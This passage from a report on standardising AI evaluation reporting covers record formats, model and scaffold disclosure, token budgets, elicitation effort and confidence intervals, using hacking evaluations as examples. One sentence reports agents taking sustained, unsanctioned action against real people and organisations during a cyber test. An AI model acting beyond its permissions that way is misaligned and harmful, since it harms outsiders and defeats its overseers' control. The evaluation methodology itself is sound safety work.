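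*Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) offers a common data format for comparing thousands of results, a task for which templates designed for people are little help. The paper gives the example of Meta's LLaMA 65B, which scored 63.7 in one published result and 48.8 in another on the same multiple-choice test of general knowledge. The two evaluators had used different software to run the test, which nobody could have learned from the scores.

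The project began with a workshop at the machine learning conference NeurIPS 2024, according to IBM Research's *Bringing a common language to AI evaluation*. About 40 researchers gave structured comments on the design, and about 110 more gave informal ones. Each record is a file in JSON, a text format that programs can read, and has five blocks of information. The right-hand column of this table shows how the hacking test from earlier would fit.

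| Block | What it stores | The hacking test |
|---|---|---|
| Source | Who produced the result, whether it comes from a run or from a published document, and the evaluator's relationship to the developer | The institute; its own run; independent of the developer |
| Model | Developer and model name; the online service or local software that ran the model | The model's name and the service the institute used |
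| Configuration | Temperature, number of samples and similar settings | The settings, with four trials per program |
| Results | One entry per metric, with its type, its range, whether a lower score is better, and optionally its uncertainty | Separate entries for 65% of trials, 82% of programs solved at least once and 44% solved every time |
| Individual items (optional) | Prompts, outputs, scores and, for agents, the record of tool use | The 200 transcripts, in a companion file |

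Separate entries for each metric would prevent a common confusion, since the institute couldn't enter "the success rate" without defining which one it meant. If an evaluator doesn't know a setting, the record marks it as missing, and software can't silently fill in a default value.

Few of the fields are required. Batzner and colleagues wanted to include old results whose details nobody can recover, so a record that omits the sampling temperature still passes the automatic check. That is sensible for an archive but too lenient for an institute, which knows the details of its own test and could be told to fill in every field.

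A field qualified for the schema only if some existing software or published result already reported it, most contributors thought it necessary for interpreting or reusing a score, and they expected others to be able to supply it. This rule keeps the schema practical, but it also ties it to current reporting practices. Hardly anyone reports how many days they spent on elicitation, for instance, so a field for that would have trouble qualifying. An institute could put the figure in a catch-all field for additional details, but software couldn't easily compare entries there because every evaluator would phrase them differently.

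By 4 May 2026 the collection had more than 200,000 results covering 22,235 models and 2,273 benchmarks. Volunteers submit records, often by converting logs or copying public leaderboards, and significant contributors can become co-authors of the project. The paper lists affiliations with universities, research centres and companies such as IBM and Hugging Face, but none with a government AI institute. Nobody can edit a record after the project accepts it, and errors lead to a visible correction or retraction. The collection includes both LLaMA scores and records the difference in software beside them.

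### What an Inspect log captures

UK AISI's evaluation software, Inspect, writes a log of each run. Batzner and colleagues provide converters that turn these logs, and the output of two other widely used packages, HELM and lm-eval-harness, into Every Eval Ever records. An institute that tests models with Inspect could therefore produce a basic record with almost no extra work.

*Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) classifies Inspect as a format for run data, meaning the prompts, outputs, scores and configuration of each run, and not as a reporting framework. This classification makes sense because Inspect's log contains what passed through the software, which leaves out much of the information a reader needs.

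| Part of the report | Available from the log | Left for a person to write |
|---|---|---|
| Test items | The prompts the model received | Why the institute chose these items and what it wanted to learn |
| Model | The configuration of the run | How the tested version relates to the public one, and whether the developer's safeguards were on |
| Elicitation | The prompts and settings in the final run | How much tuning came before it, and what the institute tried and dropped |
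| Results | Each output and its score | How people do on the same task, how to count interrupted runs, and what the score means |

The division between the columns isn't fixed. If an institute also did its tuning in Inspect and kept the logs, the logs would show what it tried but not why it stopped, which could be because the model had stopped improving or because the deadline had arrived.

Safeguards are particularly hard to document because a developer may screen requests on its own servers, where the evaluator's software can't detect it. The log might contain refusals, but a reader couldn't be sure whether the model or a separate filter produced them. The institute has to ask the developer and record the answer.

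Institutes often cannot publish the full log because it contains the test questions and, in some cases, dangerous answers. Every Eval Ever handles this fairly well, because the file with individual items is optional and an institute could publish the overall result without it.

### Evaluation Cards, a display for readers

Reuel and colleagues built Evaluation Cards to turn machine-readable evaluation records into something ministers and buyers can read. The cards combine run data from Every Eval Ever with public model catalogues and with benchmark descriptions that a language model extracts from papers and websites.

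To decide what an evaluation card should contain, Reuel and colleagues coded 730 recommendations from 52 papers on evaluation practice, published between 2020 and 2025, and interviewed 12 people in technical, development and policy roles. The resulting framework covers an evaluation's design, preparation, execution, maintenance and publication. The cards include only items that authors are likely to publish anyway. Reuel and colleagues argue that earlier forms and checklists were not widely adopted because they duplicated work that evaluators had already done for their system cards.

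A card replaces the usual bare statement of model, benchmark and score with a path of up to five levels. Reuel and colleagues use the claim that GPT-5 scored 0.994 on MATH, a set of mathematics problems:

1. The family is the group of related benchmarks, here everything derived from MATH.
2. The composite is a named collection that presents several benchmarks together, here the one from the company Artificial Analysis. Not every benchmark belongs to one.
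3. The benchmark is the particular test, MATH-500.
4. The split is a part of the test, here advanced mathematics.
5. The metric is the scoring rule, accuracy.

The impressive figure therefore applies to one part of one version of the test. The same structure would suit government results. UK AISI's ranges could form a family, with The Last Ones and Zero Energy as separate benchmarks. A journalist who followed the path from family to benchmark would then be less likely to describe one range while citing a score from the other.

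Each card also shows four signals that help a reader judge a result:

- Reproducibility warns when settings are missing, mainly the temperature, a second control on randomness called top-p, the token limit, the prompt template and the reasoning setting.
- Completeness shows how much of the framework the available documentation covers.
- Provenance shows whether the developer or somebody else reported the score, along with known risks of relying on the benchmark.
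- Comparability warns when evaluators used different setups or got clearly different scores.

Separate views for researchers and policy readers partly resolve the conflict between what a minister needs and what another institute needs. However, the five reproducibility settings don't include the scaffold, so an agent test could avoid the warning without reporting its scaffold, which may change the score more than temperature does.

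Reuel and colleagues ran the system on 5,816 models, 635 benchmarks and nearly 102,000 results. At least one of the basic settings was missing for 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and metric. The typical benchmark had documentation for 10.7% of the fields. Where a developer and an outside party had both reported a result, the developers' records contained none of the settings, while the outside parties' records contained 16.6%.

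These figures probably overstate how much evaluators withhold. Many records come from leaderboards, and a setting missing there may be in an appendix that nobody has copied over. Anyone who relies on the public record would still have trouble finding that setting.

Only one party had reported a score for 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark. Where several organisations had reported the same metric, their scores differed by more than a 5% threshold in 51.9% of cases. This is probably the paper's most useful result for institutes. Without the settings, nobody can tell whether the model, the setup or chance caused the difference.

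EvalCards, proposed in November 2025, is separate from the work of Reuel and colleagues despite the name. Comparing the two, they class EvalCards as a partial framework for what to report, with no benchmark descriptions, schema for run data or tool for monitoring what people publish. They class another template, Eval Factsheets, the same way.

*Audit Cards* (2025), by Staufer and colleagues, proposes fields that are useful to institutes and that the other formats mostly lack. They cover who the auditor is, what the evaluation covered and how, what resources and access the auditor had, how the process protected its integrity, and who reviewed the work. Canada's ISED wants conflicts of interest disclosed, and these would fit naturally in the fields on the auditor's identity and access. For example, an institute that depends on a developer for early access could say so there.

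### Expert consensus and use by governments

All these templates reflect their designers' choices, even after wide consultation. Evals Consensus set out to ask experts more systematically which practices they would recommend. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer questions in several rounds and see a summary of the panel's views between rounds. The group registered its procedure in advance and invited people from government, policy, universities, industry and evaluation practice, as the newsletter issue *2026 February "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026) reported.

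The group released its first guidance after a public consultation. According to AI Evaluation Digest's *2026 June "AI Evaluation" Digest* (2026), it recommends shared practices for constructing, documenting, maintaining, using and reporting evaluations. Individuals and organisations from several sectors signed a statement of support. This is better evidence of agreement than one team's template, though signing a general statement does not commit signatories to a particular list of fields. The panel may also lean towards people who already favour more disclosure, because the project invited experts to nominate themselves. McCaslin and colleagues note in another context that earlier research has found selection bias in Delphi panel recruitment.

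Of these formats, Every Eval Ever has the clearest uptake, since Evaluation Cards runs on it and 30 organisations contributed the results that Reuel and colleagues analysed. A published exercise scored reports against STREAM, but those reports were older than the standard, so the scores don't show whether companies follow it.

Of the formats described here, only the Inspect log comes from a government institute. UK AISI made it for its own tests, and other evaluators use it because they use the Inspect software. A common record between institutes therefore seems more feasible than a common template, which the Network's members have already failed to agree on. Two institutes that ran their tests in Inspect could exchange logs in confidence and publish the converted summaries. Each would still have to write down the purpose, the tuning and the state of the safeguards, and for a chemical or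 biological test it could take the questions from STREAM.

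## Reporting the model, the scaffold and the elicitation effort

NIST's draft, the Network's guidance and Canada's minimum list between them recommend most of the fields that describe the model, the scaffold and the elicitation effort. For several of these fields, there is a documented case in which a missing detail would have changed a reader's conclusion.

### Model version, serving and safeguards

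A developer may send an institute several checkpoints, which are copies of a model saved at different stages of training, under the same product name. Anthropic gave UK AISI two checkpoints of Claude Mythos Preview. In its first evaluation, AISI found that the model couldn't complete Cooling Tower, a cyber range that includes industrial control systems. McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026), in *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, used the newer checkpoint, which they describe as the first model to solve both of AISI's cyber ranges from start to finish.

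A reader who knew only the name "Mythos Preview" would find two contradictory results from AISI. The checkpoint may not explain the whole difference, since AISI could also have changed the number of attempts between the tests. But without an identifier for each checkpoint, the reader wouldn't know that AISI had tested two models. For a model that runs on the developer's servers, the identifier is the exact string that the evaluator's software sends to request it. For an open-weight model, it can be a hash, a short code computed from the model's files that changes if anybody alters them.

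The model identifier needs a date beside it, because a company can change the service behind a name without changing the name. The date lets a reader match the result to the service as it ran that week, including any fault the company later admits.

Results can also depend on which company ran the model. Several companies may sell access to the same open-weight model, but one might store its parameters at lower precision to save memory (quantisation) or accept shorter inputs. In the hacking example, a service that accepted half as much text would force the scaffold to discard old commands sooner, and the model might then repeat an attack that had already failed. The Network warns that such changes are hard to detect from overall scores. It suggests first running a few items, comparing the results with the developer's published scores, and investigating any large gap. An institute could report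 the outcome in one sentence. A gap wouldn't prove that the service was at fault, though, because the developer probably used a different scaffold.

Reasoning effort needs two entries, the setting and the amount of reasoning the model actually did. AISI found this when it examined 6,390 transcripts from nine models, each of which had attempted 71 cyber tasks ten times. It had set reasoning to "high" wherever a model offered the option and allowed up to 4,096 reasoning tokens per message. Two models from one developer used hardly any reasoning tokens, while two from another used about as many reasoning tokens as output tokens. A report that gave only the setting would have implied that all four reasoned the same amount.

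The labels also differ between companies. McFadyen and colleagues ran every model at what they call high effort, which meant "xhigh" for Anthropic's models and "high" for OpenAI's. Small differences in effort can have a large effect on cost. On a coding leaderboard by the company Snorkel AI, GPT-6 Astra solved 16.3% of stages on the strictest measure at extra-high effort, for $3.87 a stage, and 14.8% at medium effort, for $1.33. The leaderboard also lists the scaffold version, which differed between the two runs, so readers can see that effort may not account for the whole gap.

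The report should also state the temperature, but doing so doesn't replace repeated trials. The Network notes that outputs vary even at a temperature of zero, for instance because of how the provider groups requests.

The same AISI transcripts show why the state of the safeguards matters. One model didn't engage with the task in at least 30% of its attempts. It typed refusals into the tool for submitting answers, and called that tool about 60,000 times in 710 attempts. The scoring software recorded these refusals as failures to hack. AISI called this a serious fault in its results, because it couldn't say whether the model could solve tasks it hadn't tried. For another model, 31% of transcripts contained a notice that the request had violated the developer's usage policy, which suggests a filter outside the model.

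The entry "safeguards off" is not detailed enough. An institute should state which safeguards the developer removed, whether the institute tried to bypass any others, and how often the model still refused. The refusal rate is easy to compute and lets a reader check whether the safeguards were off in practice.

### The scaffold and its limits

A change of scaffold can more than double a model's score. *CORE-Bench Hard*, a leaderboard at Princeton University, ranks agents on reproducing the results of scientific papers. It has three results for the same model, Claude Opus 4.5, two of them on the page *Claude Opus 4.5 (November 2025)* and the third on the page *Claude Code*:

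| Scaffold | Accuracy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| HAL Generalist Agent | 33% | $127 |
| CORE-Agent | 42% | $169 |
| Claude Code | 78% | $87 |

The best scaffold was also the cheapest. Its lead over the other scaffolds grew when the Princeton team corrected a few grading errors by hand, and the team then declared the benchmark solved. Results from CORE-Agent alone would have suggested that the benchmark was less than half solved.

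The choice of scaffold doesn't always matter this much. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, a 2026 conference paper, compared three open-source scaffolds with two models on 50 programming tasks. Pass rates for the same model differed by at most 8 percentage points, and all but the largest gap could have been chance. One likely reason is that all three scaffolds are general-purpose tools, whereas Anthropic builds Claude Code for its own models. However, the number of tokens needed per solved task differed by a factor of up to 40. Scaffolds that score about the same under a generous token limit could therefore score very differently under a tight one, so the scaffold's name is hard to interpret without the token limit.

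Reports should give the scaffold's version number because companies update these tools often. Snorkel AI's two GPT-6 Astra runs used versions 0.153.3 and 0.159.2 of OpenAI's Codex. An institute that writes its own scaffold should number the versions and, ideally, publish the code.

AISI's description of its transcript study is a good example for the rest of the entry. The agent worked in an isolated Linux computer with five tools: Python, a command line, two programs for analysing compiled software, and one for submitting answers. It could submit any number of answers, and an attempt ended when it submitted the right one, used 2.5 million tokens or exceeded the model's context window. Without the list of tools, a reader couldn't tell whether a model that failed to analyse a program lacked the skill or the tools. It also helps to state how often the model used its tools. Three of the nine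 models called a tool in fewer than 75% of their messages, and AISI thought that changing its prompts might have raised the rate.

Internet access affects the score because a model may find the answers online. The Network recommends switching it off unless the task needs it. Internet access also affects safety. AISI disclosed in 2026 that agents had taken sustained, unsanctioned action directed at real people and organisations during a routine cyber evaluation. An institute should state whether the agent had no internet access, access to a few approved sites or open access, and whether the logs contain attempts to go beyond what was allowed.

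#### Context handling

Whether a model can use a large token budget depends on how the scaffold handles a long record. At each step, the scaffold sends the model the whole record so far, so the total token count includes the same text many times. Suppose each step adds 10,000 tokens and the model can take in 200,000 at once. The record reaches that size after 20 steps, when the total is 10,000 + 20,000 + … + 200,000, or 2.1 million tokens. If the scaffold can't shorten the record, the trial ends there, even with a budget of 50 million tokens.

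Many scaffolds solve this with *compaction*, which replaces the older part of the record with a summary. McFadyen and colleagues had the model write a summary whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens. Another institute that copied their budgets but not this rule would stop many trials early and might conclude that the model was weaker. The summary can also omit important details, such as a password the model found earlier, so institutes should report who or what writes it and when.

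#### Limits on steps, tokens, time and money

Evaluators set limits in different units, which makes their results hard to compare. SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software engineering tasks, has no published token limits, so McFadyen and colleagues estimated what evaluators usually allow by converting step limits into tokens, using their own runs. Their estimates range from 473,000 to 16 million tokens per trial, a factor of more than 30. The conversion would have been unnecessary if the evaluators had reported the average number of tokens used.

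An institute should report all four limits, noting any that it didn't set, and the share of trials that reached each one. If half of the failed trials ran out of time, the time limit probably lowered the score. If nearly all of them ended because the model kept repeating itself, more time would have done little to raise the score.

The limit on submissions is easy to overlook. On Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects, McFadyen and colleagues let models answer repeatedly. This added 9 points to the success rate without feedback on whether the answers were right, and 25 points with it. Such feedback is realistic for hacking, because an attacker soon finds out whether a stolen password works. It is less realistic for exam questions, because a user who could check the answer wouldn't need to ask the model.

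### A score at one budget and a curve over budgets

A single score depends on when the evaluator stopped the test. If the model was still solving new tasks when its budget ran out, the score is only a lower bound on what it can do with that scaffold. Plotting the success rate against the budget shows whether this happened.

The evaluator can plot the whole curve from one set of trials by running each trial up to a high limit and recording how many tokens each success used. The success rate at budget *t* is the share of all trials that succeeded within *t* tokens. In the hacking example, 130 of 200 trials succeeded. If 76 of those successes used at most 2.5 million tokens, the curve passes through 38% at that budget and ends at 65%.

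This method assumes the agent would have behaved the same way under the smaller limit. An agent that knows it is short of tokens might submit a rough answer early, so the low end of the curve is an estimate, though probably a good one for agents that don't know their limit.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, from March 2026, shows how much a low token limit can understate what a model can do. AISI and Irregular, a company that tests the security of AI, each ran some of their private hacking tasks on models released before and during November 2025. AISI allowed 50 million tokens per attempt and Irregular 1,000 steps, and both used some form of compaction. About 8% of AISI's tasks were solved only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Newer models gained more from the extra budget than older ones.

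Each doubling of the token budget raised AISI's success rate by roughly the same number of points. Going from 25 million to 50 million tokens therefore raises the rate about as much as going from 2.5 million to 5 million, at ten times the cost. Runs cost about $10 on average, and all cost less than $60. At the average cost, five attempts at each of 71 tasks would come to around $3,500 per model, which an institute with AISI's budget can easily afford.

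AISI acknowledges that it had too few runs to estimate the success rates precisely and couldn't separate the scaffold's contribution from the model's. But the basic result has held up in later work. McFadyen and colleagues, who also work at AISI, ran ten models on 71 hacking tasks, and all ten were still improving at 50 million tokens.

Any institute could include McFadyen and colleagues' test for "still improving" in a report. They subtract the success rate at half the limit from the rate at the full limit, then divide by 0.301, the base-10 logarithm of 2. The result is the number of percentage points that a tenfold increase in budget would add if the curve kept its slope. If the model in the hacking example reached 59% at 25 million tokens and 65% at 50 million, the result would be 6 ÷ 0.301, or about 20 points. They call growth weak if it is below 1 point, which is a strict standard.

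A flat curve doesn't always mean that the model has reached its best. On The Last Ones, AISI's older range, both Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Mythos Preview levelled off within 100 million tokens. Sonnet 4.5 seems to have reached a stage it couldn't pass, whereas Mythos Preview had completed most of the attack. Reports therefore need to give a curve's height as well as its slope.

#### Budgets and estimates of progress

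The token budget also affects estimates of how fast models are improving. Evaluators often measure capability as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes with a given reliability. AISI's *More compute, more capability*, from mid-2026, uses a reliability of 80% and finds that the best models' horizon on hacking tasks was roughly 2 hours with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours with 50 million. Among models released over the previous year, the trend in time horizon was about 60% steeper at the higher budget.

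AISI attributes this to longer tasks needing more tokens. Across its own hacking tasks and METR's software tasks, it found that a task taking a person ten times as long needs roughly five to ten times as many tokens. A fixed limit therefore cuts off the longest tasks first, and those tasks distinguish the best models. No model completed The Last Ones, an attack that would take a human expert about 20 hours, with a budget below 30 million tokens. An institute that stopped at 10 million would have reported that no model could finish it.

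The 14-hour figure deserves some caution because the longest task in AISI's suite was 12 hours, according to its May 2026 analysis. Unless AISI has since added longer tasks, the estimate is longer than any task it tested. An independent study by Lyptus Research found a similar effect within a narrower range. According to The Decoder, it put the horizon of GPT-5.3 Codex at 3.1 hours with 2 million tokens and 10.5 hours with 10 million.

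#### Where a curve adds little

Outside hacking, the gains from a larger budget vary a lot. McFadyen and colleagues compared the usual limit on five benchmarks with a much higher one, averaged over six models:

| Benchmark | Usual limit (tokens) | Higher limit (tokens) | Average gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humanity's Last Exam | 64,000 | 5 million | 11.9 |
| FrontierMath (advanced mathematics) | 1 million | 10 million | 11.7 |
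| TerminalBench (tasks on the command line) | up to 7.3 million | 10 million | 1.3 |
| SWE-Bench Pro | up to 16 million | 30 million | 0.3 |
| HealthBench (medical questions) | 16,000 | 10 million | 0.3 |

The gains on the first two benchmarks differed widely between models, and the FrontierMath figure is based on only 12 problems. The HealthBench result gives the clearest reason not to pay for a long run, because all six models levelled off within the usual limit.

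The gains on TerminalBench and SWE-Bench Pro are small partly because evaluators already allow large budgets on these benchmarks. AISI reports a gain of about 25% on software tasks from the same two benchmarks, but it measured the gain from 1 million to 10 million tokens, so both figures can be right. A report that claims a gain from extra compute has to give the starting and ending budgets.

An institute should also state how it divided its token budget between attempts. McFadyen and colleagues compared one long attempt with ten short ones that used the same total number of tokens, and counted a task as solved if any attempt succeeded. On HealthBench, the ten short attempts raised the success rate from 50% to 78%. On FrontierMath they made little difference, and three of the newest models did slightly worse. The ten-attempt figure also assumes that somebody can pick out the correct answer,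 which a patient with ten different diagnoses can't do.

### What the evaluator tried before the final run

Readers can't tell from the final run's settings how hard the evaluator worked to find them, so the evaluator has to record that work separately. AISI's *A structured protocol for elicitation experiments*, published in July 2025, describes a checklist for its researchers. They choose a baseline for comparison, plan their analysis and run a small pilot study. They then report failed experiments as well as successful ones, in a consistent format, so that colleagues don't repeat them.

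AISI cites research in which elicitation improved performance as much as a 5- to 20-fold increase in training compute would have. It designed the protocol for sharing knowledge inside the institute, and outside readers of its published results would need a shorter version of the same record.

The list of settings that the evaluator tried and dropped shows other institutes which ones to skip, and it shows how much picking the best setting could have inflated the score.

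Suppose an institute tries 20 prompts on the same 50 programs, and each prompt would succeed 60% of the time in the long run. Chance alone makes each measured score vary by about 7 points. If the scores varied independently, the best of the 20 would be around 73%, and the institute would report that instead of 60%. The real inflation would be smaller because the prompts tend to fail on the same hard programs, but it wouldn't be zero.

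#### Separate items for tuning and scoring

The standard remedy is to tune on some items and score on others. The Network calls failure to do so "one of the most common and consequential mistakes" in elicitation, and recommends three separate groups:

- An exploratory set of about 2 to 5 items, which the evaluator works through by hand to see how the model behaves.
- A tuning set of 70 to 80% of the items, for choosing prompts, settings and other parts of the procedure.
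- An evaluation set of 20 to 30% of the items, which the evaluator doesn't look at until the tuning is over and which provides the reported score.

The percentages are a rule of thumb, and they fit small benchmarks badly. With 50 programs, an institute might use 3 for exploration, 35 for tuning and 12 for the final score, so each of the 12 would be worth more than 8 points. To keep 50 programs for the final score at the same proportions, the institute would need about 200 in total. The Network accepts that the absolute size of the tuning set usually matters more than its share, so an evaluator with 2,000 items has no reason to use 1,500 of them for tuning.

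The split also makes scores harder to compare. Two institutes that divide the same public benchmark at random will score their models on different questions, and neither result will be directly comparable to a published score on the full set. They could agree on the split in advance or publish the identifiers of the items in each group. An institute should also state whether it kept similar items together. If five programs contain the same flaw and four of them are in the tuning set, the fifth is a poor test of how the system handles unfamiliar problems.

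Some problems will appear only in the final run. METR (2024) distinguishes real failures from spurious ones, which come from the test rather than from the model's abilities. In the hacking example, a crashed server would be a spurious failure and a misunderstood flaw would be a real one. Under METR's approach, the evaluator can still correct spurious failures in the final run by fixing the cause and rerunning the trial, or by counting the trial as a success. Real failures that remain after tuning have to stand. Because this gives the evaluator a lot of discretion, a report should state how many final trials the evaluator corrected, how and why. In particular, it should give a reason that readers can check for counting any failed run as a success.

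#### Measuring effort

There is no standard unit for elicitation effort. Several measures are available, and each can mislead on its own:

| Measure | What a reader learns | How it can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Staff hours | How much attention the model received | Skill varies, and a scaffold built for earlier models may have taken months that nobody counts |
| Money or tokens spent on tuning | The scale of the search | Software that rewrites prompts automatically can spend a lot and find little |
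| Number of configurations tried | How far luck could have inflated the best score | Twenty small changes of wording count as twenty |
| Gain from the baseline to the final setup | Whether tuning mattered for this model | A poor baseline makes the gain look large |
| Gain from the last few rounds of tuning | Whether improvement had stopped | The evaluator may simply have run out of ideas |

AISI noted in its transcript study that a pass rate alone doesn't show whether more engineering would help, or how much each extra unit would add. The last row of the table comes closest to showing this. If an institute has space for only two of these figures, staff hours and the gain from the last rounds are probably the most useful, because together they suggest why the institute stopped tuning.

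Elicitation effort also has to match the purpose of the evaluation. AISI uses elicitation partly to represent attackers with different skills and resources. A report about what an amateur could do with a model shouldn't rely on results from three weeks of expert tuning, though a report about a hostile state probably should.

### Identical settings or the best settings for each model

An institute that compares models has to decide whether to test them all with the same settings or tune the settings for each. Suppose it developed its scaffold and prompts while testing model A, and now wants to compare A with model B on the 50 programs. With identical settings, A scores 65% and B scores 50%. After two weeks of tuning for B, B scores 68%. Which model is better at hacking depends on whether the reader wants to know how they perform in this setup or what a determined attacker could achieve with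 either.

Identical settings suit a buyer who already has the software and wants to know which model to put into it. They also suit research on trends, because a change in the score is more likely to come from the model. For this reason, McFadyen and colleagues kept the scaffold, prompts and budgets fixed across three successive models from each of two companies. However, a fixed setup may favour the model or generation of models that the evaluator designed it for.

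Giving scaffolds identical token budgets may not make a comparison fair. METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) gave each model the same budget whichever scaffold it used, with 8 million tokens for Claude Opus 4.5 and 16 million for GPT-5. To check whether this was unfair to Claude Code and Codex, which might use more tokens than METR's own scaffolds, METR plotted each agent's score against the tokens it had used, counting unfinished runs as failures. Equal token use can also mean unequal costs, since companies charge different prices.

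Testing each model at its best settings suits questions about danger, because an attacker can choose whatever works. But an institute may know one company's models better or have more time for one of them, in which case the comparison will partly reflect those differences. Best settings also make trends harder to interpret, because the evaluators' skill improves along with the models.

The information that a report needs depends on the choice:

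- With identical settings, it should name the model on which the evaluator developed them and explain why they are a fair choice for the others. It should also give the signs of a poor fit for each model, such as refusals, a low rate of tool use or many trials that reached a limit.
- With the best settings for each, it should list the final settings and the tuning effort model by model. It should also state whether every model had the chance to use the same scaffolds and tools, and whether the budgets matched.

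The grading rule and the final test items should be the same in either case. An institute with enough resources should publish both comparisons, with the common setup as a baseline. Readers could then see from B's 18-point gain from tuning that the baseline understated it, while A's 1-point gain would suggest that A had already received its share of elicitation effort. Using common settings and a wide range of budgets takes fewer resources. McFadyen and colleagues recommend this for tracking trends, since models that look equal at a small budget may differ at a large one.

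### A sample disclosure

For the hacking example, an institute could cover all of these fields in a passage like the following. The model, the scaffold and the figures are invented.

> We tested Model A, checkpoint a-2026-07-30, from 3 to 14 August 2026 through the developer's own service. The developer told us that it released the same checkpoint to the public on 20 August and ran the model at full precision with a context window of 400,000 tokens. We set reasoning effort to "high" and temperature to 1. The model used a median of 1,900 reasoning tokens per message. The developer switched off its request filters for our account but didn't retrain the model to refuse less. The model refused in 2 of the 200 trials, which we counted as failures, and we didn't try to bypass its refusals. The model worked through Harbour 2.1, a scaffold that we built in Inspect, with a command line, Python and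 a decompiler. It had no internet access, and we found no attempts to obtain it. Whenever the record passed 130,000 tokens, the model replaced the older part with a summary. We stopped trials at 50 million tokens or 12 hours and set no limit on steps or spending. Of the 70 failed trials, 31 reached the token limit and none reached the time limit. The model could submit any number of codes and learned at once whether each was correct. Trials cost $11 on average and $48 at most. We divided 203 programs into 3 for exploration, 150 for tuning and 50 for the final score, and kept programs with the same flaw in the same group. Tuning took 60 staff hours and $8,400. We tried 14 combinations of prompt and tools, all listed in the appendix, which raised the success rate on the tuning programs from 49% to 66%. The last four combinations added less than 1 percentage point. We dropped a second model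 that checked each command, because it doubled the cost and solved no more programs. We didn't change the setup or correct any result after we opened the final programs. The model succeeded in 38% of trials within 2.5 million tokens, 52% within 10 million, 59% within 25 million and 65% within 50 million. The rate was still rising at the limit, so more tokens would probably have raised it further. We also tested Model B with the same scaffold, tools and limits, and tuned its prompt separately for 60 hours.

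These details would fit on one page. Most are in the institute's own logs and notes, provided someone kept track of the hours. Three depend on the developer: the precision at which it ran the model, the state of its filters, and whether the public version is the same as the tested one. The institute can partly check the last by running some of the tuning programs on the public model after release. If the developer won't answer a question, the institute should write "not disclosed" so that readers can tell a refusal from an oversight.

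## Reporting statistical uncertainty

Even when a report describes the test completely, the score depends partly on chance, because the institute might have chosen other items and the model might have behaved differently on another trial. ISED gives a 95% interval of 74% to 89% for its model with 83 correct answers out of 100. It doesn't say how it calculated the interval, but Edwin Wilson's 1927 formula gives the same result.

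Suppose the model's true success rate is q. On n questions, its score will vary around q with a standard error of √(q(1 − q)/n). Wilson's interval contains every value of q for which the observed score, p, is within z standard errors, where z is 1.96 for a 95% interval. A true rate of 70% is outside the interval, because 83% would be 2.8 standard errors above it. A true rate of 75% is inside, because 83% would be only 1.8 above it. Squaring this condition gives a quadratic equation in q, and its two solutions are the ends of the interval:

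[p + z²/(2n) ± z√(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] ÷ (1 + z²/n)

With p = 0.83 and n = 100, the part before the ± is 0.849, the part after it is 0.076, and the divisor is 1.038. The interval runs from (0.849 − 0.076) ÷ 1.038, or 74%, to (0.849 + 0.076) ÷ 1.038, or 89%.

The more familiar formula, p ± z√(p(1 − p)/n), gives 76% to 90%. This hardly differs from Wilson's interval here, but the familiar formula fails on small tests. If a model succeeds in 10 of 10 trials, it gives an interval of 100% to 100%, while Wilson's gives 72% to 100%. Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Position*, advise against such approximations below a few hundred items because the error bars are usually much too small. A report should name its formula and give the raw counts so that readers can recalculate the interval.

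ISED describes the 95% interval as the range of scores to expect if somebody repeated the test with different questions of the same kind. That is slightly wrong, because the repeat's score would also vary by chance, so about one repeat in six would fall outside the first interval. The 95% means that if institutes ran many such tests, about 95% of their intervals would contain the true rate.

The Network lets evaluators report standard errors, confidence intervals or credible intervals (the Bayesian counterpart of confidence intervals), but they have to state which they used. A score of 83 out of 100 has a standard error of about 4 points. If it were reported as "83% ± 4" without a label, a reader who assumed a 95% interval would think the score about twice as precise as it is. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, prefers confidence intervals partly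 because standard errors encourage overconfident conclusions.

### These items or similar items

*Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey et al., 2026; NIST AI 800-3) distinguishes *benchmark accuracy*, which is performance on the fixed set of items, from *generalized accuracy*, which is performance on all potential items similar to them. The best estimate is often the same for both, but the uncertainty intervals differ.

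Suppose an institute runs n items K times each, and the model has its own true success rate on each item. Two quantities determine the standard errors:

- B is the variance of those rates between items. It is large when the model nearly always solves some items and nearly always fails others.
- W is the average variance within an item. It is large when the model succeeds on some trials of an item and fails on others.

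For benchmark accuracy, the standard error is √(W/(nK)). It excludes B because repeating the test on the same items doesn't change the mix of easy and hard ones. For generalized accuracy, the standard error is √(B/n + W/(nK)), which includes B because a new set of items could be easier or harder by chance.

For example, an evaluation might have 100 items with 5 trials each, a mean score of 0.60 and a between-item variance of 0.10. The total variance of a single trial is 0.60 × 0.40 = 0.24, so the within-item variance, W, is 0.24 − 0.10 = 0.14.

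| What the interval covers | Standard error | Half-width of the 95% interval | Interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| These 100 items | √(0.14/500) = 0.017 | 3.3 points | 57% to 63% |
| Similar items | √(0.10/100 + 0.14/500) = 0.036 | 7.0 points | 53% to 67% |
| Neither (all 500 trials treated as independent) | √(0.24/500) = 0.022 | 4.3 points | 56% to 64% |

The interval in the last row comes from putting all 500 trials into the formula for a single proportion, which is an easy mistake to make. The formula would be correct for 500 different items tried once each. With 5 trials per item, the interval is too wide for performance on these specific items and too narrow for performance on similar items.

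The error can be larger in practice. *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?* (2026) analyses 14 models on a coding test, with five runs per model on each of 99 problems. The typical interval from pooled runs was about twice as wide as it should have been for those problems, and about half as wide as it should have been for new ones. Differences in difficulty between problems accounted for about 74% of the total variance, compared with 42% in the example above.

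The choice can change a decision. If a ministry planned to act if a model succeeded on more than 55% of such tasks, the 60% score would clear the threshold for these 100 items but not for similar ones.

#### Calculating the two intervals

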